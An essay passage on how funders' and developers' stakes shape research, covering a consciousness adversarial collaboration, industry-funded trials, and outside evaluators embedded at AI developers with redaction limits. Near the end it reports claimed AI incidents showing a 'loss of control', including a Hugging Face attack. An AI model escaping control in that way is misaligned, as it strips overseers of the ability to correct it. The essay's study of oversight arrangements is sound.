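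A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part in this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts affect one another, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and its co-authors included leaders of both camps.

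*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the team recorded the brain activity of 256 people, and the results didn't fully support either theory's central prediction. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared. The team found a strong response in the same areas when the image appeared, but no burst when it disappeared. They also didn't find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted.

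The team declined to name a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Early results had already prompted more than 100 researchers to sign an open letter in September 2023 calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news coverage had presented the theory as a leading one, and that the experiments had not tested its core claims. Calling a rival theory unscientific gives people a reason to ignore the evidence for it, much as distrust does in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

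Even so, the collaboration produced results that count against both theories, from a test both camps had accepted as fair. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice, again with people from both camps. The data bore more directly on the dispute between Killingsworth and Kahneman, who disagreed about the shape of one curve, whereas a theory of consciousness can lose a prediction about one brain area and keep its main idea. Participants in the forecasting project on AI risk also still disagreed widely at the end, although they understood one another's arguments.

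### Separating the funder from the researcher

A company that only supplies money has less control than one that also picks the researchers and sees the drafts. At least 23 of the 25 later heart trials received industry money or free drugs, and only two of the 25 found a benefit on the main outcome. Industry support evidently didn't guarantee a favorable result when a public agency led the trial. But these trials were also registered, and there were hardly any without industry support to compare them with, so Kaplan and Irvin's figures can't show how much public control contributed to how few trials found a benefit.

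Pooled funding does more to weaken the effect of stakes, because no single funder chooses the researcher. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has received money from both the US government and the car industry since 1980. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and demanded the data. The institute chose outside researchers, who got access to the original records and tried other methods of analysis. In 2000 they largely confirmed the findings. Critics could no longer object that only the original researchers had checked the data.

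Outside replication mostly corrects bias in design and publication, and often comes late. Public funding doesn't remove identity stakes. Public agencies paid for the Minnesota diet trial, but its investigators left many of the results unpublished.

### Evaluators inside AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Developers had previously kept much tighter control over outside evaluations. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it.

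That month the companies also signed the White House accord, which calls on each developer to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* covers the accord and the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describe Anthropic's arrangements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one of OpenAI's arrangements.

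| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, under Anthropic's plan for non-profits | Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to an employee's | METR, after redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when announced | Not settled; Anthropic says it may approve reports by new evaluators |
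| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Six weeks with selected models and tests | Transluce, after redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |
| White House accord | Not specified | The developer | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hugging Face investigation | Probably the non-profits' donors | OpenAI | Six days over three visits | METR and Redwood Research, after redactions |

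The developer chooses the evaluator every time. Anthropic's choice of Accenture is the hardest to defend, since the two companies already run a joint business group. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to keep a partner happy. METR is less exposed to that pressure. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its funding update.

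METR soon used its access to report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic claims that Claude leads 26% of that work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. In October, Anthropic had described narrower grounds for redaction, such as customer data and some details of model design, but METR's report says the company could remove anything non-public.

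Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers can't check METR's conclusions against the missing evidence. METR's readers are still better off than readers of the gabapentin trials, because METR could tell them that evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it.

OpenAI named Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have much less access than an employee does. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements and that the industry has no standard for such assessments yet.

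Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give it some protection. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

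Such rules help only if employees are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

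Evaluators have a stake too, because a developer that dislikes a report does not have to invite them back. METR and Redwood Research admitted that they worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of the drafting and redaction decisions in their Hugging Face report. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it, though they said that apart from the redactions they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

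The investigators also had limited time, as they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts because there was so much material, although they considered the agents' judgment much worse than a human researcher's.

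Embedded evaluators can make it harder for a developer to hide results or describe them too favourably, so they mostly reduce the effect of stakes on publication and judgment. They have less influence over the choice of questions. OpenAI, for example, limited METR's first assessment to one large training run, although METR can set its own priorities within that run. None of these arrangements obliges a developer or a government to act on what the evaluators find. Independence also doesn't make the tests accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings researchers tested.

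An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, can prevent a developer from dropping its evaluators, which the voluntary accord can't do. Such a law will change less if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Courts can go further by making a company hand over documents it wants to withhold, which is how researchers learned much of what they know about the tobacco industry. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers may see records that no invited evaluator has seen.
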